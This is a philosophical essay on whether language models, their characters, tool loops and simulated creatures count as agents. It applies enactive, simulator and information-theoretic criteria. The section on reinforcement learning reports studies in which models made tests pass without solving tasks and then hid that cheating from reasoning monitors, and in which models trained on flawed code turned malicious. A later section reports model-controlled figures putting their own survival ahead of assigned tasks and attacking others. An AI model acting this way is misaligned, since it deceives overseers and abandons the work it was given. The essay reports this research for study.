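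Keshet's conclusion is about moral responsibility, which demands more than agency, but one of his examples bears directly on goals and beliefs. A model may generate a claim that people ought to keep their promises in one conversation and a justification for breaking them in another, without any attempt to reconcile the two. If a single speaker produced both passages, that speaker has no settled view about promises, but it is not obvious that there was a single speaker.

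### The model and the characters it produces

*Simulators*, an influential 2022 essay by the pseudonymous writer janus, distinguishes a language model from the characters in the text it generates. The essay compares the model to the laws of physics, which govern the movement of both people and rocks but do not share the people's desires. Similarly, a model trained to predict text can continue a story about a smuggler by working out bribes and border crossings, or just as readily continue one in which the police catch him. janus calls the model a simulator and the things it simulates "simulacra".

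The characters are odd agents, if they are agents at all. Several can be in the same scene, and any of them can vanish when the scene changes. A clever villain may make a foolish mistake because that is how such stories usually go. The philosopher David Chalmers, whom janus quotes, compared the early model GPT-3 to a chameleon that takes the shape of many agents, or an engine that drives them. He suggested that we should perhaps assess the systems that the engine drives for agency.

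janus tests the idea that the model is an agent with the single goal of predicting text well by asking what such an agent would do. It would presumably steer conversations toward text that is easy to predict, try to improve its own predictions and resist being switched off. We have no reason to expect any of this from a model that has only been through pretraining. During pretraining the network predicts text that people have already written, so its outputs don't affect what it has to predict next, and the training program never rewards it for such effects. Training is designed to reduce prediction error, but we need some further reason to say that the network wants to reduce it.

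Murray Shanahan and colleagues developed a related account in *Role play with large language models* (2023). They proposed describing a chatbot as playing a character, so that we can use ordinary words such as "believes" for the character without applying them literally to the model. In their example, a user plays twenty questions with a chatbot, asking it to think of an object and then trying to guess it. When the user gives up, the chatbot names an object that fits all its answers. But if the user regenerates that reply, the chatbot may name a different object that also fits.

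A person playing the game would have had one object in mind from the start. The character talks as if it did too, but the text so far fits several objects, and there may be nothing that determines which one it is. In the terms of List and Pettit's test, the character may seem to have a belief that doesn't correspond to any state of the model. This is easy to fix here by having the model first write the object down in a part of the context that the user cannot see. That note can then determine the answer for the rest of the game.

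### Goals that hold for the character and fail for the model

The test of robustness covers different situations depending on whether it is applied to the model or to the character. Suppose a developer instructs a model to play the prosecutor in a mock trial. When the user produces an alibi, the prosecutor looks for a gap in it, and when the user discredits a witness, the prosecutor turns to the fingerprints. The arguments change but the aim of a conviction stays the same, much as the robot's movements vary but the bottles end up upright. In another conversation, the same model plays the defence and works just as flexibly for an acquittal.

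Let C be the set of all contexts that the model could receive, and let C_p be those that begin with the instructions for the prosecutor and continue in any way. The behaviour consistently serves a conviction across C_p but not across C, which also includes contexts for defence lawyers and unrelated characters. The goal of securing a conviction is therefore robust for the character but not for the model. If the user could talk the prosecutor out of the goal with an irrelevant remark, it would not be robust for the character either.

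This method could make any goal look robust if we chose the contexts after seeing the results. If we defined a character as whatever appears in the contexts where the model argues for a conviction, the character would be devoted to convictions by definition. The observer therefore has to fix the range of contexts in advance, for example by specifying the opening instructions and letting everything after them vary.

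Shea, in *Representation and Agency*, argues that an AI system should need some unity of purpose to count as an agent. The prosecutor has such unity within the trial. A model straight from pretraining seems to have very little, because it can serve so many incompatible purposes. An actor also plays incompatible parts but has purposes that persist between performances, such as earning a living. We would need to know whether a language model also has purposes that persist across the parts it plays.

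### What reinforcement learning changes

Reinforcement learning may give a network aims of its own, and not merely those of a character it plays. Consider two networks that play chess. The first learns to imitate grandmasters, and the second learns by playing games and receiving a reward for each win. In a position where a grandmaster would probably overlook a winning sacrifice, the first network makes the same mistake and the second plays the sacrifice. Both seem to try to win, but only the second does so regardless of what a human player would do. Language models start out like the first network, but we might expect them to resemble the second more as they undergo more reinforcement learning.

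The evidence from experiments with language models is mixed. In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported that models cheated at programming tasks, for instance by making tests pass without solving the problem, and openly described the cheating in their written reasoning. When the researchers penalized such reasoning during reinforcement learning, the models kept cheating but stopped mentioning it. This is hard to explain as imitation of a familiar type of character. A simpler explanation is that the models tended to get the reward by whatever means worked.

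Jan Betley and colleagues found something different in the same year. They trained a model on examples of code with security flaws, and it began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. When the researchers presented the flawed code as teaching material, the effect largely went away. A shift toward the sort of character who would sabotage a user's code would explain this better than a narrow goal of writing bad code, since such a character would probably behave badly elsewhere too. Betley's group trained their model to imitate examples, while Baker's group used rewards, so the two results fit the view that imitation mostly selects characters and reinforcement learning mostly builds aims, though two experiments are limited evidence.

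Post-training also narrows the gap between model and character by making the helpful assistant the default. The set of contexts that produce the assistant then includes most of the contexts in which the model is used. If the assistant has stable goals, an observer who treats them as the model's own will usually predict its behavior correctly, and will be wrong mainly when a user asks it to play the pirate.

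### One boid, the flock and the program

Simulations raise the same question of which thing to test. In Reynolds's flock, the candidates are a single boid, the whole flock and the program that moves all the boids.

List offers a criterion that we can apply to the flock. We have reason to regard a group as an agent in its own right if we can't make sense of its behaviour without attributing agency to it. He thinks companies and states meet this condition, but pedestrians who happen to be on the same street do not. Neither do workers who go on strike together, because we can explain a strike by what each worker intends.

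List and Pettit show how a group's judgments can come apart from those of its members. Suppose a committee of three will approve a route only if it is both safe and short:

| | Safe? | Short? | Both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First member | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second member | Yes | No | No |
| Third member | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each member is consistent, but different majorities hold that the route is safe, that it is short, and that it is not both. To be rational, the committee can't decide each question only by the votes on that question. It could, for instance, vote only on safety and length, and derive from those results whether the route is both. It would then approve a route that two of its three members reject, so the approval is a judgment of the committee and not of most of its members.

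A flock of boids has no such procedure. Its heading is roughly the average of its members' headings, and it has no set of judgments to keep consistent. Each boid avoids obstacles and stays near its neighbours, which fully explains why the flock splits around an obstacle. The flock therefore has a weaker claim to agency than a single boid, however purposeful it looks on the screen. The program running the simulation holds all the information and does all the calculations, but it would run just as well with rules that scattered the boids. It resembles the simulator that janus describes, which runs every character but has none of their aims.

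The comparison between boids and characters is less exact. Each boid has its own entry in the program's memory, and the program applies the rules to that entry. A character in a chatbot's reply has no such entry, which makes it more like a glider in the Game of Life, a simulated world in which each square of a grid turns on or off according to the state of its neighbours. A glider is a pattern of five squares that reappears every four time steps, one square further along a diagonal. The program has no entry for the glider, so an observer has to pick it out.

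Biehl (2018), in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, proposes a way to do this. An entity, in his sense, is a pattern across space and time in which every part makes every other part more probable. For a pattern x and one way of dividing it into parts x₁ to xₙ, he compares the probability of the whole with what it would be if the parts were independent:

log [ p(x) / (p(x₁) · … · p(xₙ)) ]

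If two parts each occur with probability 1/4 and occur together with probability 1/8, the fraction is 2 and its logarithm is positive. If they were independent, they would occur together with probability 1/16, and the logarithm would be zero. Biehl calculates this logarithm for every possible division of the pattern and takes the smallest. If the smallest is positive, the parts are more likely to occur together than if they were independent, however the pattern is divided.

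The idea extends naturally to characters. A pirate's first line and his later lines make each other more probable, while the weather report in the next conversation is independent of both. This would let us treat the pirate as a single thing without finding him in the network. It would not show that he is an agent, since soap bubbles also pass the test, as Biehl notes, and he does not try to define what it means for an entity to pursue a goal.

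### Whether a tool loop remains the same agent

The tool loop is the remaining candidate. It can keep notes, act on files and work on one task for hundreds of rounds, so it seems better placed than either the bare model or a passing character. Perrier and Bennett doubt that it is stable enough. They argue that before asking whether something reasons or plans, we have to be able to say which thing it is, and they set four conditions:

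- **Identifiability:** we can tell the agent apart from its environment and from other agents.
- **Continuity:** it remains the same agent from moment to moment while it runs.
- **Persistence:** it remains the same agent from one run to the next.
- **Consistency:** its descriptions and actions do not contradict one another.

Perrier and Bennett trace the difficulty to four features of language models. The models are stateless, meaning they store nothing between calls. Their outputs are partly random and sensitive to small changes of wording. They also receive everything as text, so a misleading description of the environment can alter what they do in it. Perrier and Bennett think memory and tools help but do not remove the problem. Stored notes are only more text for the model to read, and its next output may contradict them. If two loops use the same model and share some of their notes,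 it is unclear whether there are two agents or one.

The point about statelessness applies to the network, which stores nothing between calls, but not to the loop. The loop's state consists of the context, the notes and the files, and each round turns that state into the next one.

Randomness and sensitivity to wording are more serious, because they affect the loop as well. If a loop abandons its task whenever a file contains an oddly phrased sentence, it is less robust than even the bottle-righting robot. How often this happens varies between systems, and Perrier and Bennett accept that the extent of the problem is largely an empirical question. They propose that developers measure how stable a system's identity is before and during use.

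They also consider the reply that people and companies change over time but are still agents. They answer that a person persists however anyone describes her, and that a company persists because stable legal practices hold it together. The point about companies seems to allow that a tool loop could persist in a similar way. A company's identity depends on a register, a set of accounts and rules about who may sign for it, not on any one employee's memory. Developers could give a loop a fixed name, a protected record of its commitments and a rule that only one copy may add to the record. There would then be a definite answer to whose commitments they were, though whether the loop kept them would still depend on its behaviour.

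## Tests that require a system to maintain itself

A protected record could give a tool loop an identity, but people would have to create and maintain it. A bacterium builds its own membrane and repairs its own parts without such help, and so separates itself from the water around it whether or not anyone is watching. Many biologists connect agency with this ability. Sultan and colleagues (2022) define agency as a system's capacity to help keep itself in existence by regulating its own structure and activities, a definition the John Templeton Foundation describes as typical.

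Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009) give the most detailed test of this kind in *Defining Agency*. They belong to the enactive school of cognitive science, which explains minds in terms of how organisms actively maintain themselves. They want a definition that does not rely on unexplained words such as "perceive" and "goal". Ideally, they say, one could apply it to an unlabelled description of a physical system to find out whether the system contains an agent.

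### Three conditions

Barandiaran and colleagues start from a loose description of an agent as a system that does something by itself, according to goals or norms, in some environment. They draw three conditions from it:

- **Individuality:** the system sustains itself, and in doing so distinguishes itself from its surroundings.
- **Interactional asymmetry:** the system is, at least some of the time, the source of its dealings with its surroundings.
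- **Normativity:** the system's own conditions for survival make some outcomes good for it and others bad.

The individuality requirement excludes things that form a unit only because someone finds it useful to group them. A desk, a lamp and a computer make up a workplace for the person who works there, but nothing else unites them. Robots do only slightly better, because their designers' purposes determine what counts as working properly. Barandiaran and colleagues add that if an agent's boundaries always depended on an observer, that observer would need another observer, and so on without end. This argument shows that some agents must have an identity that nobody gave them, but not that all agents must, since an observer with such an identity could pick out agents that lack one.

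Asymmetry is harder to state, because a system and its surroundings always affect each other. The source of an action can't simply be whatever supplies the energy, since a gliding bird uses the wind's. Statistical measures of influence don't settle it either, because someone who dives off a cliff and someone who falls off it move in almost the same way. The solution in the paper is that an agent changes the conditions under which the interaction takes place. Let S be the state of the system and E the state of its environment. Each affects how the other changes:

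dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)  and  dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)

Here Q is the set of conditions that govern the interaction, such as whether there is ground underfoot. For a limited time T, the agent changes one of these conditions, p:

Δp = H_T(S)

By pushing off, the diver replaces solid ground with free fall, and gravity then pulls the diver down. A person blown off the cliff by the wind falls in the same way but didn't make that change. Barandiaran and colleagues concede that modellers can often choose what to treat as a condition and what to treat as an ordinary variable. The observer they wanted to keep out of the definition therefore still has some influence over the result.

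Normativity requires that the system can fail by its own standards. A planet can't fail to follow its orbit, so it has no norms. A tremor caused by Parkinson's disease comes from the person's own body but serves no norm of theirs, which is why we don't call it an action. The paper compares five cases:

| Case | Is it an individual? | Is it the source? | Does the interaction serve its own norm? |
|---|---|---|---|
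| Gas in a container | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if the cell benefits |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes |
| Bacterium swimming toward food | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only the bacterium meets all three conditions. The verdicts apply to particular interactions, so the same kitten can be an agent when it walks to its mother.

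### A bacterium in a sugar gradient

A bacterium such as *E. coli* swims by rotating long filaments called flagella. When it reverses their rotation, it tumbles and sets off in a new, roughly random direction. It registers only whether the sugar concentration is rising or falling as it swims, and it tumbles less often when the concentration is rising. Suppose it swims for an average of three seconds when heading up the gradient and one second when heading down, and that both directions are equally likely after a tumble. It then spends three quarters of its swimming time going up.

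This mechanism is hardly more complicated than a thermostat's, but the bacterium absorbs the sugar and uses it to rebuild the membrane, flagella and sensors that enabled it to find the sugar. Without food it eventually falls apart, so sugar is good for it regardless of what anyone else wants. A thermostat is unaffected if the room stays cold, so the cold is bad only for the people in the room.

Barandiaran and colleagues generalize from the bacterium to a full definition in which a system is a network of processes. Each process depends on at least one other, supports at least one other, and would run down if isolated from the rest. The system is an agent when it changes the conditions of its interaction with its environment in a way that helps sustain some of those processes. The definition does not refer to cells or chemistry, and they regard life as sufficient for agency but not necessary.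 They suggest that a network of habits, each of which persists only through use, could also qualify.

### Language models, condition by condition

In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) apply the three conditions to systems like ChatGPT. They acknowledge that people who think the mind is a matter of processing information can comfortably count a language model as an agent. They reject that view because it doesn't distinguish actions from other outputs.

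A language model fails the individuality condition because it does not produce or sustain itself. People build it, run it and maintain its hardware, and its own activity leaves it unchanged. Barandiaran and Almendros also find it hard to say whether the individual would be the text passing through the network, the network itself or the hardware, which works the same way whatever it processes.

A language model fails the normativity condition because its developers choose the measure of error that training reduces, and a bad answer does not put the model at risk. As further evidence, Barandiaran and Almendros mention that ChatGPT can identify its mistakes but often fails to do so until a user asks about them. This evidence is weaker for newer systems. Barandiaran and Almendros also note that developers now build self-evaluation into "reasoning" models, and a tool loop can respond to a failed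 command without input from the user.

*Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that language models have no standards of success of their own, because they learn by imitating human text and need external signals to evaluate what they produce. This version of the argument depends less on how many mistakes a model catches. A programming loop that repairs its code until the tests pass corrects itself very effectively, but on this view the tests are still someone else's standard.

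A language model only partly fails the asymmetry condition. Barandiaran and Almendros compare its operation to rolling downhill. A prompt pushes it, and it follows a fixed, though probabilistic, path to the next output. But the model's output also enters its context, so in their analogy it can reshape the slope as it rolls. Memory, planning and tools increase this effect. If a model writes a plan and then follows it, its earlier output directs it, even though a user's request started the process.

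They liken the model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and guides himself with notes and photographs. He clearly acts, so if a tool loop is not an agent, the reason must be something other than its reliance on notes, such as its lack of a living body to keep alive.

Barandiaran and Almendros call a language model an "interlocutor automaton". An automaton, in their sense, carries out complicated operations without supervision but does not define its own identity or norms. The model is an interlocutor both because it can hold a conversation and because it is an intermediary between its users and the enormous body of writing it learned from. They also describe it as a "library-that-talks". Its output has the structure of purposeful behaviour because people wrote the training texts for purposes, but Barandiaran and Almendros deny that the model has purposes itself.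 They call translating a letter an action when a person does it but an operation when a model does.

### Boids and creatures made of cells

A boid fails the same two conditions as the chatbot. Its entry stays in the program's memory whatever it does, and flying into a wall does it no damage. The case for asymmetry is slightly stronger for the boid than for the chatbot, because turning changes which neighbours it will respond to next.

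A programmer could give the boid an energy level that falls at every time step, food that restores it, and a rule that deletes the boid when the level reaches zero. The boid would then have to eat to stay in the simulation. But the energy would not be holding the boid together, because without the deletion rule, a boid with no energy would fly on exactly as before.

Lenia, a continuous relative of the Game of Life, is a better test because it has no such rule. Each cell of its grid has a value between 0 and 1, and the program updates every cell in the same way:

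A_{t+1} = clip( A_t + Δt · G(K ∗ A_t) )

K ∗ A_t is a weighted average of the values around a cell, G converts this average into growth or decay, and "clip" keeps the result between 0 and 1. With suitable rules, some patterns, which researchers call creatures, hold together and move across the grid. Like a glider, a creature is not defined anywhere in the program, and it lasts only while its cells provide one another with the right surroundings. A cell on its own fades away. A creature therefore closely resembles the network of mutually dependent processes in the 2009 definition.

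Earlier Lenia creatures often broke up when they hit something. *Discovering Sensorimotor Agency in Cellular Automata using Diversity Search* (Hamon, Etcheverry and colleagues, 2024) used machine learning to find sturdier ones. The program repeatedly chose a target position, placed obstacles on the grid, and adjusted the rules and the starting pattern so the creature would end up near the target. The resulting creatures could get past arrangements of obstacles they had not met during the search, and they survived collisions with one another. They detect an obstacle only by how it deforms them, which is more like touch than sight.

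*Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent* (Cool, Hartl and colleagues, 2026) tested how creatures respond to missing information. Four kinds of creature were placed in ten environments containing blind regions, from which cells receive no information. Each run started a creature in the centre, facing one of 360 directions, and lasted 2,000 steps. A creature counted as dead if its total mass fell below 0.01, and as recovered if its form returned to its normal range of variation for several frames. Three of the four kinds tended to turn away from the blind regions or skirt their edges, though nobody had designed them to. The fourth usually died on contact.

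The best navigator began to turn before its body reached a blind region, because its cells respond to an area that extends beyond the body. When the researchers placed small blind spots inside the creatures, they made large changes of direction only during long recoveries in which they became badly distorted. The disturbances that could turn a creature around were therefore close to those that could destroy it. Cool and colleagues suggest that the creature's more fundamental goal is to preserve its form, and that it changes its heading to do so.

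This interpretation may give the creature too much credit. A rubber ball also loses its shape against a wall, recovers it and leaves in another direction. Unlike the ball, the creature has to be remade at every step, so there is a stronger case for calling it an individual with norms of its own. The case for calling it the source of its turns is weaker, because a turn may be only a damaged pattern settling back into shape. The tool loop, by contrast, directs much of its own activity but does nothing to maintain itself.

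### Whether simulated self-maintenance counts

A common objection is that simulated self-maintenance maintains nothing, just as a simulated storm makes nobody wet. This works against a program that represents a bacterium, since running the program breaks down no sugar. It works less well against Lenia, because a Lenia creature does not represent an animal; it is a pattern on a grid, and whether it persists is a fact about that grid.

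Enactive researchers themselves use such patterns to study what it means to be at risk. Beer and Di Paolo (2023), in *The theoretical foundations of enaction*, distinguish systemic, processual and thermodynamic fragility and illustrate all three with a glider in the Game of Life. Simulated creatures probably differ most from living ones in their energy supply. A bacterium has to obtain its own energy, while the computer updates every cell of the grid whether or not the creature survives. Some theorists include the control of energy in their definition of agency, which would exclude simulated creatures. Barandiaran and colleagues deliberately do not, so their definition allows for an agent on a grid.

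The case is different when a language model controls a simulated figure. *OpenLife* (Masumori, 2026) describes an experiment that Masumori and Ikegami published in 2025. It was based on Sugarscape, a simulation in which figures on a grid gather sugar to survive. When food was scarce, figures controlled by language models sometimes put their own survival ahead of their assigned tasks, and even attacked competitors. They seem to follow a norm of survival, but starvation removes only the figure and leaves the model that chose the attack unharmed. The model may also be continuing familiar stories in which hungry people fight over food. One could test this by replacing words such as "energy" and "death" with meaningless labels while keeping the rules the same. If the figures still protected themselves, such stories would be less likely to explain their behaviour.

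### Whether an agent's goals must be its own

Barandiaran and colleagues advise researchers not to treat a system as a model of agency if it only optimizes a function fixed by someone else. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, agree that current AI systems lack genuine agency because they pursue objectives specified in advance. They compare these systems to people raised under oppression, who absorb values imposed by others. The comparison seems to count against their conclusion, because imposed goals can limit an agent's freedom without removing its agency. Someone brought up to believe that she must always obey her husband may lack autonomy, but she still acts when she cooks his dinner.

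Dung argues in *Understanding Artificial Agency* that an account of agency should be neutral about origins and should allow different materials to support agency. Otherwise it could exclude an AI system that behaved and functioned exactly like a human. He adds that we might still discover that artefacts can't be agents, but a definition shouldn't settle this in advance. His point counts against dismissing a system's goals simply because they came from training. A bacterium's tendency to seek sugar came from evolution, and the bacterium didn't choose it any more than a language model chooses its training.

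Enactivists reply that a system's history doesn't matter. Sugar is good for the bacterium because of what it does for the bacterium now, and a cell assembled in a laboratory with the same organization would pass the same test. The 2009 definition is therefore neutral about origins, as Dung demands. Dung and the enactivists disagree instead about whether a system must have something at stake to have a goal. Dung accepts that a chess program has goals in a minimal sense if attributing them helps us to understand its play, even though losing a game does the program no harm.

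Some researchers have tried to build a goal that depends on the system's own situation. Guckelsberger and Salge, in *Does Empowerment Maximisation Allow for Enactive Artificial Agents?*, propose empowerment, which measures how much a system's actions can affect what it will sense later. Suppose a grid walker can try to move in four directions. In an open space, the four attempts lead to four different cells, so its empowerment over one step is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. In a dead end, three attempts leave it where it is and one moves it out, so there are two possible results and its empowerment is log₂ 2 = 1 bit. A walker that maximizes empowerment will stay out of dead ends although nobody has marked them as bad. But a designer still chose to have it maximize this quantity, and low empowerment need not harm it.

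### Whether self-maintenance explains agency or only its origin

Barandiaran and Almendros point out that minds arose in nature through the evolution of agency, not through playing chess. That may well explain why animals have goals, but it doesn't follow that having a goal consists in maintaining oneself. Feathers may have evolved for warmth, but flying doesn't consist in keeping warm. Wong (2025), in *Interrogating artificial agency*, raises a related objection to theories that require every agent to have the same inner workings as a chosen model agent. He argues that such theories are chauvinistic unless their proponents can show why other architectures could not support agency.

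A hunger striker is a difficult case for the view that norms come from survival. She refuses food for a political goal, and her refusal is clearly an action. Enactivists answer that people maintain more than their bodies. Barandiaran and Almendros describe a person as a mesh of habits that sustains itself through what the person does. One of the two struggles to get a sentence right because he identifies as a philosopher, and the striker may likewise be maintaining her identity as someone who does not give in.

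This answer accounts for the hunger striker, but it makes language models harder to exclude. If commitments can supply norms without serving the body, lacking a metabolism is not enough to rule a model out as an agent. The question is then whether a machine could have commitments that persist because it acts on them and would fade if it stopped.

### Memory and long-running systems

Long runs mainly affect the asymmetry condition, because a loop that works through hundreds of rounds on one request causes much more of what happens than a chatbot answering a single message does.

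A loop's stored notes may be too durable to count as something the loop sustains, and so may not contribute to its individuality. The notes do shape what the loop does next, which produces more notes. But the 2009 definition requires each part of the network to run down when it is cut off from the rest. Notes on a disk remain intact for years after the loop has stopped, unlike a habit, which weakens without exercise.

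The normativity condition has changed least. *Synthetic Linguistic Agency* (2026) defines a form of precariousness that an artefact has if the conditions for its continued functioning can deteriorate, its own actions affect whether they do, and these changes shape its later behaviour. The paper judges that persistent personal agents, a family of AI assistants, take part in language but are not precarious by this standard. Masumori similarly calls what current language-model agents do "sophisticated automation, not autonomy", because they pursue tasks that people define and evaluate.

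An ordinary tool loop comes closest to maintaining itself when it replaces a history that has grown too long, as Codex does automatically. Barandiaran and colleagues would not count this as self-maintenance, because they treat a subsystem that follows a fixed rule, whatever the state of the whole, as an outside constraint on the agent. A loop that determined for itself which notes it needed to continue working would come closer to meeting their standard.

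A developer could go further and make a loop pay for its own computing time out of what it earns. It would then stop running if it worked badly, although people would still maintain its hardware and weights. Suppose this loop and an ordinary one, whose bills a company pays, make the same repair to the same file for the same client. On the enactive account, only the first could be an agent, because only the first stands to lose anything by working badly. The difference is real, but it seems to bear more on whether the repair matters to the loop than on whether the loop made it.

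## Internal processes and outside triggers

A more common reason for denying that a chatbot is an agent is that it does nothing until someone writes to it. A person left alone in a room gets up, opens a window or starts to worry about the rent, while a chatbot left alone produces nothing. The observation is correct, since the network does no work between messages, but the objection runs together three questions:

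- What starts the behaviour?
- What determines its content?
- Would the system behave differently if its actions had different effects?

An answering machine and a friend both respond when the phone rings, so the difference between them can't lie in what starts them. The machine plays the same recording to every caller, while the friend says what she thinks and would give different directions if she learned that her last ones were wrong.

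### What starts the behaviour

Animals and people also respond to triggers. A frog may sit still until an insect flies past, and a driver brakes because a child runs into the road. Braking is clearly an action even though the child triggered it, so needing a trigger does not by itself disqualify a chatbot from being an agent.

The trigger is also easy to automate. A few lines of code can start a tool loop at six every morning with a standing instruction to check a company's servers and repair any faults. If the objection were right, adding this timer would turn the loop into an agent, and an alarm clock would already have what the chatbot lacks. Anyone who replies that the timer is just another outside trigger would need a reason not to count it as part of the loop, since we count hunger and body clocks as parts of the person they prompt to act.

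A boid moves only when the simulator runs its update function, just as a chatbot responds only when it receives a message. The simulator runs this function at every tick, many times a second, so the boid seems to fly unprompted for as long as the simulation runs. Being triggered more often than a chatbot hardly makes the boid more of an agent.

A better version of the objection is that a question interrupts a person who already has plans and moods, which affect her answer, whereas a chatbot has nothing under way when it is prompted. This difference is real, and it resembles the enactive requirement that an agent initiate some of its interactions with its surroundings. But having something already under way can't be essential to every action, because a patient who wakes from a general anaesthetic and asks for water is acting, although she had no plans a few minutes earlier.

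People can act on goals that others have given them, as the obedient wife does when she cooks dinner, so a chatbot may still be an agent even if the prompt supplies its goal as well as setting it going. At a symposium that Facal (2026) describes in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*, Jeff Sebo warned against holding AI to a stricter standard than people. The source of the goal matters less than how much of the behaviour comes from the system once something has set it going.

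### Measuring self-determination in bits

Bertschinger, Olbrich and colleagues (2008), in *Autonomy*, tentatively proposed a way to measure this. Let S be the system's present state, S′ its next state and E the state of its environment. H stands for entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits: the result of a fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and the result of tossing a coin with two heads has an entropy of 0. The measure is

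I(S′; S | E) = H(S′ | E) − H(S′ | S, E)

The first term on the right is an observer's uncertainty about the system's next state when the observer knows only the environment. If it is zero, the environment controls the system completely. Biehl connects this term with action because, in his sense, a pattern can act only where its surroundings allow more than one continuation. The second term is the uncertainty that remains when the observer also knows the system's present state. The difference is how much knowing the present state, in addition to the environment, helps predict the next one. In the full version, E includes the environment's history as well as its present state.

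Three systems, each with a single bit of state, show how the measure works. In each case, the environment is an independent, fair coin toss at every step, and the system is equally likely to start at 0 or 1.

| System | Next state | Uncertainty given E | Uncertainty given E and S | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copier | Same as E | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Latch | Same as S | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
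| Coin-flipper | A toss of its own | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |

The copier scores 0 because the environment determines everything it does. The coin-flipper is unpredictable, but it also scores 0 because its present state has no influence on its next one, so randomness does not count as self-determination. *How Organisms Gained Causal Independence and How It Might Be Quantified* (Farnsworth, 2018) similarly requires that an agent's "will" come from a non-random process inside it.

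The latch's score is less impressive than it looks, because the latch only remembers. A light switch that nobody touches would score the same if it were equally likely to be on or off. In a later summary, also titled *Autonomy*, Bertschinger (2009) reports a close relationship between autonomy and memory. The score also depends on the latch having two possible states. A latch that always held a 1 would score 0, because there would be nothing to predict.

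The measure works well only for systems that can't influence their environment. Suppose the latch also writes its bit on a wall, so that E always equals S. An observer who reads the wall can then predict the next state perfectly, so the score drops to 0, although the latch works as before. For systems that fully control their environment, Bertschinger and colleagues therefore leave out E and use I(S′; S), which again gives the latch a score of 1 bit.

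When a system and its environment influence each other, it is unclear which deserves the credit. Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014), in *The Information Theory of Individuality*, show that one can divide the same total in two ways:

I(S′; S, E) = I(S′; S) + I(S′; E | S) = I(S′; E) + I(S′; S | E)

The first division attributes to the system everything its own state can predict, and the rest to the environment. The second attributes to the environment everything the environment's state can predict, and the rest to the system. If the observer knows how the system and environment are connected, Bertschinger and colleagues can often decide between the divisions with a causal version of the measure. In the wall example, one could change the writing and see whether the latch changes too.

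Even this fails when the system and the environment determine the next state only in combination. Suppose S′ is 1 when exactly one of S and E is 1, like a staircase light controlled by a switch at each end. Neither S nor E alone provides any information about S′, but together they determine it. The measure that includes E gives this system 1 bit, and the one that leaves E out gives it none. In *Quantifying Reinforcement-Learning Agent's Autonomy, Reliance on Memory and Internalisation of the Environment*, Ingel, Makkeh and colleagues (2022) separate this joint information from the information that only the system's own state supplies. They suggest that the information from the system's state alone may be the better measure of autonomy.

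### A lost boid and a well-trained walker

To apply the measure to a boid, suppose we track only its heading and allow four equally likely directions. A boid that always takes its neighbours' heading is a copier and scores 0. A boid that has lost its flock responds to nothing and keeps its heading, so it is a latch with four states and gets the highest score, log₂ 4 = 2 bits. A normal boid, which combines its own heading with its neighbours', scores in between.

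Ingel and colleagues found something similar in a walker that collected food appearing in the corners of a five-by-five grid. The walker gained 10 points for reaching the food and lost 1 for each move. They defined its state as the corners it was heading for. When food seldom disappeared, the best policy was always to go after it. Once the walker had learned this policy, its state added no information about where it would head next, because the food's location already determined that.

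So a high score is not evidence of pursuing a goal, because a system that pursues something in a changing world has to let the world influence what it does. The measure does seem to capture reliance on memory. In a second experiment, Ingel and colleagues trained a neural network to reproduce a repeating pattern that was sometimes hidden from it. When they hid the pattern more often, the network's own memory accounted for a larger share of its next state.

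### Whether a chatbot's earlier words are part of it

The chatbot's score depends on where we draw its boundary. Suppose a user asks for two sentences praising either cats or dogs. The chatbot is equally likely to choose either animal for the first sentence, and it always writes about the same animal in the second. We want to know what determines the animal in the second sentence.

The same network producing the same text can score 1 bit or 0, depending on whether its first sentence counts as part of the chatbot or part of the environment. If the sentence is part of the chatbot, the environment is just the user's message, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about the animal. Knowing the sentence removes that uncertainty, so the chatbot scores 1 bit. If the sentence is part of the environment, the environment already determines the animal, so the chatbot scores 0.

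The words in a chatbot's context can be counted as part of the system or as part of its environment, and there are arguments for both. The network stores nothing between calls and receives its own words in the same way as the user's. If a developer inserts a sentence that the model never wrote, the model will often continue as if it had written it. This suggests that the words belong to the environment. But without them, the system is only a set of fixed weights, with no changing state that could determine anything. The case for including the words is stronger for a tool loop, because its program carries the context from one round to the next and acts on the plans in it.

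Krakauer and colleagues prove that neither version of the measure falls as we add more to the system, so we can't choose the boundary by looking for the highest score. They propose adding parts until further additions no longer help predict the system's future. In a conversation, this rule would probably include the user, since the user's next message depends on the reply. That fits van Lier's suggestion that the agent is the user and chatbot together, but by the same reasoning, two friends deep in conversation might count as one individual.

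Even with the wider boundary, the chatbot's 1 bit is doubtful evidence of autonomy. The software chose between cats and dogs at random, so the chatbot behaved like the coin-flipper at first and like the latch afterwards. If the software always chose the most probable token, the user's message would determine the whole reply, and the score would be 0 wherever we drew the boundary, even though the network would be doing the same calculations.

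Albantakis (2021) points out in *Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata* that a measure of autonomy may capture only random noise in the system if the observer takes enough of the environment's history into account. People would also score poorly on such a measure, because much of what a person says at forty comes from what has happened to her. Albantakis argues against discounting memory altogether, since memory frees a system from its immediate surroundings.

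The measure also leaves out the weights. They do more than anything else to determine how a chatbot responds to a given message, but they don't change during a conversation, so they can't add to the score. Comparing models is one way to capture their influence. If one model always praises cats and another always praises dogs, knowing which is running provides 1 bit of information that the user's message doesn't. This seems closer to what people mean when they ask whether a reply came from the chatbot. But the weights came from training, so we still need to ask how much of the credit belongs to training.

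### Whether the behaviour depends on its effects

A latch determines its own next state but does not keep its bit in order to achieve anything. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a definition of agents based on this difference. An agent is a system that would change its policy, the rule by which it chooses actions, if those actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to block a pipe may be the perfect size for reducing the flow of water, but it would be the same size if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to maximize profit would change the price if it learned that its customers had become more price-sensitive.

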